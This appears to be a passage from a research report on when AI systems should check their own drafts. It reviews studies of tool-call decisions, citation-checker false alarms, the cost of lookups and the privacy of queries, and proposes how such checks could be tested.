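The date is especially useful because a model can't have learned the name of a package that didn't exist when its training ended. If the name came from the model's memory, it was a guess. Similarity to a real package's name is a weaker sign but a common one. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were one character away from a real one. Raj and Sahu's detector relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package had a GitHub link, which together made up 82% of its decision. An attacker could easily add a link, so it is safer to follow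 it and check whether the project there tells users to install this package.

If the assistant finds that the email-validation package for the sign-up page has been in the registry for ten years and that its project page gives the same install name, it can keep the package. If the package was first uploaded three weeks ago and has no source code to read, the assistant should switch to an established package or write the few lines of validation itself.

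## Whether models know when a check is needed

To apply the decision rule, an assistant working on its own has to estimate how likely each item is to be wrong and then act on that estimate. Most tests of these abilities use general questions and give the model a search engine or a calculator. In these tests, models skip many necessary lookups and make many unnecessary ones.

### Three abilities behind one decision

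To check the Marsh and Okafor citation sensibly, an assistant has to estimate how likely the citation is to be wrong, judge whether a bibliographic database would reveal the error, and then send the query. It could fail at any of these steps. It could be certain of an invented paper. It could doubt what the paper found, but consult a database entry that lists only the title and authors. Or it could doubt that the paper exists, have the right database available, and deliver the plan without checking. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes monitoring, such as judging how likely an answer is to be right, from control, which is what a system does with that judgement.

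Accuracy with tools switched on doesn't measure any of these abilities separately. Two assistants could each answer 95 of 100 questions correctly even if one searched every time and the other searched only for the 30 answers it would otherwise have got wrong. The five wrong answers don't help much either, since an assistant may have skipped a search, received bad results or misread good ones. Yona and colleagues likewise object that benchmarks scored this way reward successful retrieval without testing whether the model understood why it had to search.

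*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) includes 398 tasks that need no tools, such as translating or summarising a text. The model Qwen3-max completed 96% of these correctly, but it called at least one tool on 81% of them.

To choose which answers to check, a model needs confidence scores that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 60% confidence, but identical scores can't show which answers to look up. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores for realistic factual questions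 mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25 of 100 questions wrong. To cut its wrong answers to 5, it has to withhold 52% of its right ones. An assistant that looked up the withheld answers instead would make about 59 lookups, 39 of them on answers that were already right. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would make about 41 lookups, about 21 of them needless.

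### Need defined separately for each model

Many earlier tests labelled each question as needing a tool or not, and applied that label to every model. But a strong model may not need the calculator that a weak one needs for 867 × 671. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines need by what each model can do alone. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and a tool counted as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong.

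They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions built around common misconceptions. Each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model needed the tool and whether it called it:

| | Model called the tool | Model did not call the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | Right decision | Missed call |
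| **Not needed** | Needless call | Right decision |

The mismatch is the share of questions with a missed or needless call.

| Model | Arithmetic: missed | Arithmetic: needless | Arithmetic: mismatch | Factual: missed | Factual: needless | Factual: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% |
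| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% |

Depending on the model, 26.5% to 54.0% of the decisions on arithmetic and 30.8% to 41.8% of the decisions on factual questions were mismatches. No single bias explains this. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often but tended to search too little, while Qwen3-4B tended to use the calculator slightly too little and search slightly too much.

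In seven of the eight combinations of model and task, the model was more likely to call the tool when it needed it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, searched on 43% of the factual questions it needed help with and 21% of the others. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which used the calculator on 25% of the problems it couldn't solve without it and 31% of those it could.

But in seven of the eight combinations, the model would have had a lower mismatch if it had never called a tool. This is partly a fault of the measure, which counts missed and needless calls as equally bad. In most combinations the model could answer a clear majority of questions without a tool, so never calling one scores well.

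The result also depends on how strictly one defines need. When Cheng and colleagues required a model to answer a question correctly in fifteen tries out of fifteen instead of five out of five, the average share of factual questions counted as needing a search rose from 22.5% to 31.4%. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, a lookup may be worthwhile for a court filing but not for a pub quiz. The mismatch also doesn't reflect whether a tool call would have helped.

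### The gap between recognising need and acting on it

Cheng and colleagues examined the models' hidden states to find out where the mistakes arise. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for each token in a question. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool, using the labels from the ten unaided runs, and another to predict whether the model would call it. They tested both on the 30% of questions that they had kept out of training.

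They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 in many layers of most models. On factual questions, it reached that level in far fewer layers, probably because a long sum looks difficult, whereas an obscure question can look just like an easy one. The probe for tool calls did well on both tasks.

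For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers then compared whether the model needed the tool for each question, whether the probe predicted that need, and whether the model made the call. In most mistakes, the probe correctly predicted from the model's hidden state whether the tool was needed, but the model's action didn't match. Many of the mistakes occurred when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they weren't confined to borderline cases.

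This suggests using the probe to control the tool. The researchers forced a call whenever the probe predicted need and blocked calls otherwise. On held-out arithmetic problems, the mismatch fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, it fell from 30% to 20% and from 29% to 16%, respectively. Because the calls follow the probe exactly, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error. An error of 16% to 20% suggests that, on factual questions, recognising need is still a substantial problem, as well as acting on it.

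A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about need, but not that the model uses it. On arithmetic, the probe may partly detect long expressions. Cheng and colleagues accept that their evidence about recognition is only correlational. Their evidence about action is stronger, because shifting the hidden state along the direction found by the action probe reversed 66% to 100% of the mistaken decisions.

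They also found that the two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular in the last layers at the final token, just before the model chooses its next word. They think this explains why recognition doesn't lead to action. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of individual questions, because probes that rely on different features can have nearly perpendicular directions even when their predictions are related.

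When the researchers first asked the models whether a tool was necessary, the answers correlated poorly with measured need (−0.04 to 0.23). Llama-3.1-8B said the tool was unnecessary for every factual question. On 18% to 49% of questions, asking also changed whether the models then called the tool. A test that begins by asking a model what it needs may therefore not reflect what the model does in ordinary use.

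All four models are small, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to large models. Cheng and colleagues repeated the probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found a similar pattern in its hidden states, but they didn't report its mismatch. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how models discover tools, small models tried the tools because they had to, and large models tried them as a precaution. Mid-sized models often gave up looking for tools and attempted tasks they couldn't do without them.

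Li and colleagues did test large models and found a similar gap by a different method. They asked each model to list the tools a task required, then separately let it do the task. On the 398 tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5.5 listed none for 68% but used none on only 33%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, the figures were 45% and 14%. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, listing none for 24% but using none on 46%. However, Li and colleagues labeled each task as needing the same tools for every model, so some of the calls they counted as needless may have helped.

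In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate their confidence before and after solving each problem. The ratings were meaningfully related to whether the answers were right, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low.

The researchers then wrote a program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings to decide when the model should try a problem again. The model's score on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where the model had low confidence in its first answer, and fell from 67% to 64% where it had high confidence. The retries used no external records, but a similar program could trigger lookups. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed all of the study's reliability tests, so a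 developer would need to test each model before relying on its ratings.

### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues separate a model's need for help from the utility and affordability of using a tool, because a model may need help that the available tool can't give. A model needs help if its unaided answer falls below an acceptable standard. Utility is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it, and it can be negative. Using the tool is affordable if the gain justifies the cost. For example, a model that can make only twenty calls should make them on the twenty items where it would gain the most.

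To measure utility, Wu and colleagues ran each item once with no tool and once with a compulsory tool call. In a third condition, called self-decision, the model chose for itself. In the main task, seven models each wrote a paragraph about 500 entities from real chat logs, such as people, places and products. The score is the share of claims in the paragraph that were correct, according to another model with web search. The hindsight best takes the better of the no-tool and always-tool scores for each item. These are the results for five of the models, with the share of items searched in brackets:

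| Model | No tool | Always tool | Self-decision | Hindsight best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 used search on about a third of the items and scored no better than it did without search. The hindsight policy searched only slightly more often, so GPT-5.5's main problem seems to have been choosing the wrong items to use search on.

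However, the hindsight score exaggerates what better judgement could achieve. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so taking the better of two runs raises the average even if searching makes no difference. If each run were equally likely to score 0.75 or 0.95, the average would be 0.85, but the better of two runs would average 0.90. Wu and colleagues also describe the hindsight score as an upper bound that a real system could not achieve.

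Searching sometimes made the output worse. Wu and colleagues grouped the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, into low, middle and high bands. With search, 44% of the 350 items that had scored low or middle without it moved to a higher band, but 32% of the 150 items that had scored high moved to a lower one. One item that fell was "Sky Blue", which the model had described without a factual error before it searched. Chance probably accounts for some of these falls, since an item in the top band can only stay there or drop. Checking after drafting might do less harm, because the assistant could keep its draft unless the record contradicted it.

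The models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B was good at judging when it needed help, but its searches often didn't match the items where searching helped. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. Llama-3.2-3B always searched, and Mistral never did. When Wu and colleagues set a price per search and a total budget, the models chose poorly which items to search for and often exceeded the budget.

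Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to estimate need from the final hidden state of each of the six open models, and these usually outperformed the models' own reports. The classifiers can also help ration searches. When the models could search for at most 40% of items, choosing the items by estimated need raised the score of Qwen3-30B-IT from 0.74 to 0.78 and that of Gemma3-27B from 0.67 to 0.71. GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing at that limit. The comparison also favours the classifiers, because the alternative simply allowed the model's own calls in order until the budget ran out. On a set of arithmetic word problems, using the classifier made Mistral perform worse.

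Estimators of utility brought only small and inconsistent gains. Wu and colleagues say this is because need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. Utility may be easier to predict for a trademark register than for the whole web, because a developer can measure how often a register search finds known conflicts and apply that rate to later names.

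### What prompts a search

Commercial assistants differ greatly in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT searched the web for 14% of 1,000 user prompts, while Claude searched for 83% of the same prompts. These rates alone don't show which assistant was closer to the right amount.

For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 400 multiple-choice questions for which it was fairly clear whether a model should search. Half were about news that appeared after the models' training, and half were about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions but for only 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 news questions, though it got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it said it didn't have enough information, even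 though it could have searched. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Mistral had instructions to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, and a software fault kept those instructions from GPT-5 mini.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also did better on news questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, giving credit for searching and then answering correctly, and mostly penalising failures to search. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a time cue, but only 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, compared with one of the 200 general questions. Neither the name Nitewren nor a line of code that imports a package contains such a cue, so models may check their own drafts less often than their results on news questions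 suggest.

A spot check from October 2026 is closer to the problem of choosing names, though it concerns existing brands. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend a brand in each of 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, and then asked which one it would pick. The model could search the web but did not do so for any of the 42. If it had a one-in-ten chance of searching for each category, it would do no searches at all only about 1% of the time.

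A search probably wasn't warranted for most of these questions. The model was recommending existing brands, so it made no claim that a name was free. No register could settle which running shoes are best, and someone who dislikes a recommended soda can buy another. A search would have been more useful for banks, mobile carriers and laptops, because interest rates, prices and product lines change. Parikh didn't compare the answers with ones the model would have given after searching, so it isn't known whether skipping the search made any of them worse. The result also doesn't show whether the model would search a trademark register before proposing a new name.

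### What the tests leave out

None of these tests fully accounts for some errors mattering more than others. Cheng and colleagues count every missed call equally, and Wu and colleagues give a false claim about a pop singer the same weight as one about a medicine. If an assistant drafts both court filings and reading lists, its average score doesn't show how many of its errors are in the filings, where they matter more.

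The tests also mostly use general web search or a calculator, neither of which closely resembles a register. An empty trademark search doesn't give a definite answer the way a calculator does. An assistant also has to choose the right record, since a web search for Nitewren might find nothing even if the register contains Nightwren for helmets.

These tests start from a question or task that the user has stated, but in a launch plan, the assistant must first notice that a name, a citation and an import line each imply a claim it could check. The definition of need also has to change, because Cheng and colleagues ask whether a model can answer a question reliably, while a pre-delivery check concerns one draft. If a model invents a citation in one of ten drafts, their method would label the request as needing a tool, although the other nine drafts are sound. Names also have no definitive set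 of correct answers to test against, since a name that nobody has yet objected to may still conflict with another.

### A test for citations, names and code

A better test could start with ordinary requests that don't mention checking, such as the one for a launch plan. The assistant would write a draft with its tools switched off. Experts would then check every citation, name and piece of code for faults, using more records and time than the assistant will have. They couldn't prove that a name has no conflicts, only report that they found none.

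The assistant would then continue from the same draft in three separate runs. In the first, it could look up whatever it chose before delivering the plan. In the second, it would have to look up every item. In the third, it would rate its doubt about each item and name any record that could settle it. The ratings need their own run because Cheng and colleagues found that asking whether a check is needed changes behaviour. The ratings would test whether the assistant can recognise likely errors. Comparing the records it named with the results of the compulsory lookups would test whether it can judge when a lookup helps. The first run would test whether it acts on those judgements.

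Testers shouldn't call a check needless just because the item turned out to be correct. Most citations in a court brief are correct, but checking each one is worthwhile because nobody knows in advance which are wrong. Testers should score the decision by the check's expected value before the lookup, based on how often this assistant makes that kind of error and how much harm the error would do. The penalty for a missed check is then the value it would have provided, and the penalty for a needless check is the amount by which the effort it takes exceeds its benefit.

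The table below is an illustration using the invented figures from the earlier examples, in which checking a court citation is worth about $180 more than it costs, checking a name on the final shortlist is worth about $46 more, and checking a short sorting function loses about 42 cents. The test has 10 citations, 10 names and 80 functions.

| Assistant | Citations checked | Names checked | Functions checked | Wrong decisions | Cost of wrong decisions |
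|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40 of 80 | 40 | $16.80 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 80 | 5 | $498 |
| Checks everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 80 | $33.60 |
| Checks nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 80 | 20 | $2,260 |

Assistant B makes far fewer wrong decisions than A, but B's wrong decisions cost about thirty times as much. B even does worse than an assistant that checks everything. It would do better than A only if each needless check cost more than $12.

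Testers may not agree on how serious an error is. They could publish the number of missed and needless checks for each kind of item, so that readers can apply their own weights. They could instead set a separate limit for each type of error and compare the resources needed to stay within both, as *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) does for checks on model answers.

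The test should also record how well the assistant checked. Searching only for the exact spelling of a name, or treating a timeout as an empty result, shouldn't earn full credit. The test would need many drafts, because if 5% of citations were faulty, 200 citations would include only about ten faulty ones. Planting faults would reduce the number of drafts needed, but an assistant's uncertainty about a planted citation may differ from its uncertainty about one it invented.

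## What unnecessary checking costs

Over-checking means making checks that cost more than their expected benefit. Checking the ten-line sorting function cost 65 cents on average, of which five cents went to the lookup and 60 cents came from false alarms. Researchers have measured false alarms better than the other costs, mostly in tests of citation checkers.

### False alarms when most references are sound

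HALLMARK, a test set by Kim and colleagues, contains 2,526 references, 1,490 of them faulty. The faults fall into 14 types, including a nonexistent conference and a famous title with one word changed. In the main comparison, twelve language models judged references from memory, and a simple program tested only whether each DOI worked. The share of sound references wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% for the program to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

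Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest detection rate, 0.916, with a false-positive rate of 0.161. If 2% of references are faulty, its precision is

(0.916 × 0.02) / (0.916 × 0.02 + 0.161 × 0.98) = 0.104.

In a batch of 1,000 references, that means 18 correct flags and 158 false ones. If 10% of the references are faulty, Sonnet raises 92 correct flags and 145 false ones, and precision rises to 39%.

Bayes' rule also lets us compare checkers by *d*/*f*, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. The odds that a flagged reference is faulty are the odds before the check multiplied by this ratio. For Sonnet the ratio is 5.7, so starting odds of 1 to 49 become 5.7 to 49, which is the same 10% probability.

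| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | *d*/*f* | Precision if 2% are faulty | Precision if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 16% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 11% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16.1% | 5.7 | 10% | 39% |
| DOI program | 22% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 4% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 3% | 13% |

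Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best precision but misses more than half of the faults. In a batch of 1,000 references with 20 faults, Sonnet would catch about nine more faults than Gemini and raise about 109 more false alarms. Sonnet is therefore the better choice if missing a fault is worse than raising about 12 false alarms. If 10% of the references were faulty, that threshold would fall to 2.3 false alarms.

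The models' ranking is more reliable than their exact rates. Kim and colleagues ran Sonnet with the same prompt in May and September 2026. Its detection rate rose from 78% to 92%, and its false-positive rate rose from 13% to 16%. Rewording the prompt moved false-positive rates by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking.

### Why a draft differs from a conference

People who write conference papers presumably take most of their references from papers they have read, so few of the references are faulty. Badalova and Mayr report that Zhao and colleagues estimated the share of invented references in 2025 at 0.21% for the preprint site bioRxiv, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN. At arXiv's rate, only about one in 46 of Sonnet's flags would be correct. These estimates leave out real papers cited with wrong details, so the share with any fault is higher. Precision can also be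 low in practice. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 6% of the candidates it checked by hand, although it deliberately counted only clear cases.

A draft that a model has written from memory is likely to have many more faults. The best model in the GhostCite study invented 14% of its citations, and at that rate about half of Sonnet's flags would be correct. But an assistant that copies its references from a database may produce fewer faults than a human author.

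The kind of fault can also change from one model to the next. Kim and colleagues also tested citations that ChatGPT had written for an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%. Sonnet detected 94% of the faulty citations from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, which more often cited real papers with wrong details. As models improve, their faults may become rarer and harder to detect, and either change lowers a checker's precision.

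False alarms also create more work for a conference than for an assistant. Each flag at a conference is an accusation against a named author, so a person has to investigate it, while an assistant can often look a reference up again for a few cents. Kim and colleagues also suggest favouring detection when authors check a paper before submission, because they expect more faults at that stage, and precision is higher when faults are common. But if the assistant automatically deletes or replaces every reference it flags, each false alarm damages a sound draft.

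### Why database access produced more false alarms

In HALLMARK, the models raised more false alarms when they could search databases than when they relied on memory, although access should have reduced them. In the May figures, Sonnet's detection rate rose from 78% to 99% when it could use a reference-checking tool, but its false-positive rate rose from 13% to 43%. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 48% when it could search the databases directly.

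Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. To test this explanation, they searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for 1,119 references and applied three rules to the same results. The last row of the table shows their own tool, bibtex-updater, which also looks for records that contradict the reference.

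| Rule for flagging a reference | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one database lacks it | 84% | 72.9% | 2% |
| At least two of the three lack it | 42% | 20.1% | 4% |
| All three lack it | 25% | 4.9% | 9% |
| Missing everywhere, or contradicted by a record | 82% | 5.1% | 25% |

Requiring all three databases to agree cut the false-positive rate to a fifteenth, but it missed three quarters of the faults. A title search matches a real title even when the listed authors are wrong, so the program also has to compare the other details.

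Another remedy is to let the checker mark references as uncertain. Bibtex-updater left 154 of the 1,119 references undecided. Among the rest, it caught 99% of the faults and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the sound references. The undecided references still take work. If the tool had flagged them all, it would have wrongly flagged 14% of the sound references.

A two-stage check sends only the references that the first stage can't settle to a slower and more expensive checker. In the researchers' version, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references and sent the other 237 to Sonnet, which could make up to five tool calls on each. Sonnet flagged 151, cleared 2 and left 84 unresolved. Counting the unresolved ones as flagged, the two stages together caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the sound ones. On a separate set of 831 references, they wrongly flagged 5.8% of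 the sound ones. If 2% of references were faulty, 35% of those flagged would actually be faulty at the first error rate and 26% at the second.

These results are probably too optimistic. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's list of error types, so they treat its scores as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. The choice of valid references also seems to improve the results, because they kept only those whose titles appeared in at least two databases. A real report that no database lists would probably cause a false alarm, but HALLMARK contains few such cases.

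The five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested on finished documents had much higher false-positive rates, partly because they misread some references. They wrongly flagged 20 to 53 of the 71 sound references (28% to 75%). RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problem references but also flagged 36 sound ones, while HalluCiteChecker caught 18 and flagged 20 sound ones. If 2% of references were faulty, about 4% of the references each of these two tools flagged would be faulty.

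### Recent papers and translated titles

Models that rely on memory often treat unfamiliar papers as invented. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% on older papers to 76% on the new ones, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 15% to 76%. Sonnet stayed at about 12% and Opus at 7%. Sonnet and Opus may have seen more of these papers in training because their training data is more recent, but recent data didn't help every model that had it.

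Reminding a model that its knowledge has a cutoff date didn't reliably solve the problem. With the reminder, GPT-5.1 answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent references but also for 53% of the older ones, most of which it had judged without the reminder. Sonnet was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones. Databases help with recent papers, but Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to add a new preprint. An assistant should therefore give little weight to a failed search for a paper from last month.

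*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes a large screening at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Software extracted the references from submissions and checked them against several databases and the web. The organisers report that the system had a "significant false positive rate", partly because some authors had translated foreign titles into English, so no record matched. Area chairs reviewed the flagged references, then the programme chairs checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

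The conference had 19,525 valid submissions. If each had 40 references and 2% of the references were faulty, a checker with Sonnet's error rates would raise more than 120,000 false alarms. ACL also had people confirm every automated flag before rejecting over 100 accepted papers.

### When the lookup returns something wrong

A lookup can also make an answer worse by returning misleading information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI agents under three conditions, in which the search tool returned accurate pages, no evidence, or passages from the wrong pages. Most of the questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. The scores measure how closely the answer's words matched the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match.

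| Model | No evidence | Accurate results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

All three models did worse with consistently wrong results than with no results. Wrong passages on a related topic were nearly as harmful, leaving Qwen with a score of 9.5. But when the first result was misleading and later ones were accurate, Qwen scored 39.1. A single bad lookup therefore does much less harm than a source that keeps returning bad results.

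An agent can check a search result by asking again. Zhang and colleagues fetched two results for each query and accepted one only if the two shared enough words. Otherwise, they told the agent there were no results. With 70% of results corrupted, this raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama's by 4.8. In the runs they analysed, the check never accepted a corrupted result, but it rejected many accurate ones. Losing a result does more harm to the score of a model that can't answer without it, and Llama scored only 2.9 with no evidence. Zhang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, although their test of it within a single model was inconclusive.

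The experiment's setup is closer to searching with a broken tool than to an ordinary database lookup, and all three models are old. Its agents also wrote their answers from the search results, whereas an assistant checking its output before delivery already has a draft to fall back on.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary tool errors in agents that answer questions about images. Of 15,782 tool calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% did the reverse, and 78.3% didn't change whether the answer was right. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a false report that a tool had failed to find a plainly visible object. The model's probability of answering that the object was there was 0.14, compared with 0.99 after an accurate report. Instructing the model to distrust such reports raised the probability only to 0.46. An empty search for a real paper might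 mislead an assistant in the same way. Needless tool calls can also lower accuracy on easy problems, even when the tool works correctly.

### Time and money

The lookup itself is cheap. OpenAI charged $10 per 1,000 web searches in August 2026, or one cent each, and Anthropic listed the same price in March. Both charge separately for the text that the model reads. Anthropic's pricing documentation implies a standard price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so reading 10,000 tokens of search results would cost four cents. At five cents per lookup, the seven checks on the bicycle-light launch plan would cost about 35 cents. Bibliographic databases and public registers are often free to search, but having the model read the results still costs money.

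The number of searches can be hard to predict. In *Heads up*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user expected to pay $1.71 for 57 calls at three cents each. The bill was $4.41, because one call could trigger several searches and OpenAI charged for each. That is about 147 searches, or 2.6 per call.

Kim and colleagues also timed their citation checkers. Sonnet took about 7 seconds per reference from memory and 10 seconds with the reference-checking tool. They estimate that each reference cost 0.3 cents to check without the tool and 1.3 cents with it. Checking 40 references one after another with the tool would take about six minutes and cost 53 cents.

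Dealing with false alarms would take much longer. If nearly all 40 references were sound, Sonnet with the tool would wrongly flag about 17, which would take the user over 50 minutes to review at three minutes each. The two-stage check would wrongly flag about two, which would take about six minutes. When people have to review the flags, lowering the false-positive rate saves far more than using a cheaper database.

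### Ways to ration checks

Some researchers have tried to avoid unnecessary tool calls rather than reduce the resources each call uses. Their methods are relevant to pre-delivery checks, but so far they have tested them only on other tasks.

Liu and colleagues built ToolGate, a small classifier that reads the agent's work so far and its proposed tool call, then decides whether to run the call. They trained it to approve calls like those that had turned a wrong answer into a right one in a run that ended correctly. With the smaller of two models, ToolGate cut tool calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question. Across both models, it cut spending on tokens by about a third while keeping average accuracy about the same. The training labels miss some useful calls, because a call that helped only later in the run is labeled useless. A version for citations would need many past drafts with records of which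 lookups found a real fault.

Feng and colleagues' method chooses how many tools to give an agent before it starts a task. A separate program ranks the tools by likely usefulness, and the method sets how far down the list to go. The main form of the payoff is 1 if the chosen tools include everything the task needs and 0 otherwise. In either case, λ times the tools' total cost is subtracted, where λ sets how much cost matters.

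Suppose a task needs both of the first two tools, and each tool carries a penalty of 1, weighted by λ = 0.12. Choosing no tools gives a payoff of 0, choosing one gives −0.12, and choosing both gives 0.76. A rule based only on the next tool's payoff would stop immediately, because the first tool is useless without the second. Feng and colleagues avoid this by training their system to compare stopping now with the best result available further down the list. The same problem can arise with citations if an empty result from one database means little until a second database confirms it.

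In simulated customer service for a shop, the method gave the agent an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, with a similar success rate. In some other settings, a carefully tuned threshold on each tool's score per unit of cost did about as well. That simpler rule may be enough when the lookups don't depend on each other.

Another method chooses between checkers while the work is going on. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* tests two small models as cheap checkers, costing 0.10 and 0.20 per answer, and an expensive reference check costing 1. The method works like this:

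1. It picks one of the cheap checkers, favouring whichever has recently offered the better balance of accuracy and cost.
2. It combines that checker's score with how often the other attempts at the same question gave the same answer.
3. It accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends those in between to the expensive check.
4. It also sends a few of the confident decisions to the expensive check, to find out whether the cut-offs are right, and adjusts them.

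On a set of maths problems, a method that chose which checker to use cost 0.31 per answer, compared with 0.34 and 0.37 for two alternatives that each paired a cheap checker with its own expensive backup. It wrongly accepted 16% of the incorrect answers, while the alternatives accepted 58% and 77%. But it wrongly rejected 19% of the correct answers, compared with about 8% for both alternatives. It chose the cheapest checker 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% of the time on hard ones.

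For citations, the quick checks could be searches of different databases, and the thorough one could be a person reading the source. Occasionally checking confident decisions seems especially useful, because errors the system accepts with confidence would otherwise go undetected. But a system that accepts 16% of faulty items would be unsuitable for court filings, and the method can't be applied directly to names, because even a thorough check can't establish for certain that a name is free.

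### What a query reveals

False alarms, bad results and fees have been measured. No one seems to have measured how pre-delivery checks affect the confidentiality of queries or the load on public records, or what effect their repeated warnings have, so the size of these drawbacks is a matter of judgement. Feng and colleagues, for example, name privacy exposure as a drawback but don't measure it.

A lookup sends part of the draft to whoever runs the record, which can expose inventions and business plans as well as unannounced names. Searching for a light that brightens when an accelerometer detects braking could reveal an invention before the firm files a patent application. A lawyer's query could disclose which company a client plans to buy. The assistant's developer usually has the draft already, so the added exposure is to the record's operator.

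At least one company has acted on such queries. In January 2008, the domain registrar Network Solutions began reserving domain names that people had looked up on its site, so for several days nobody could buy those names through a competitor. The company said it was protecting customers from speculators who might do the same. The case shows that a search for an unused name can be valuable information, though it doesn't show that trademark offices or patent databases misuse queries.

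For an invention, the worst outcome would be losing the right to a patent. A query that only the search company can read probably doesn't make the invention available to the public, but a leaked or published log might. If the firm has promised a partner to keep the design secret, the query itself might also break that agreement.

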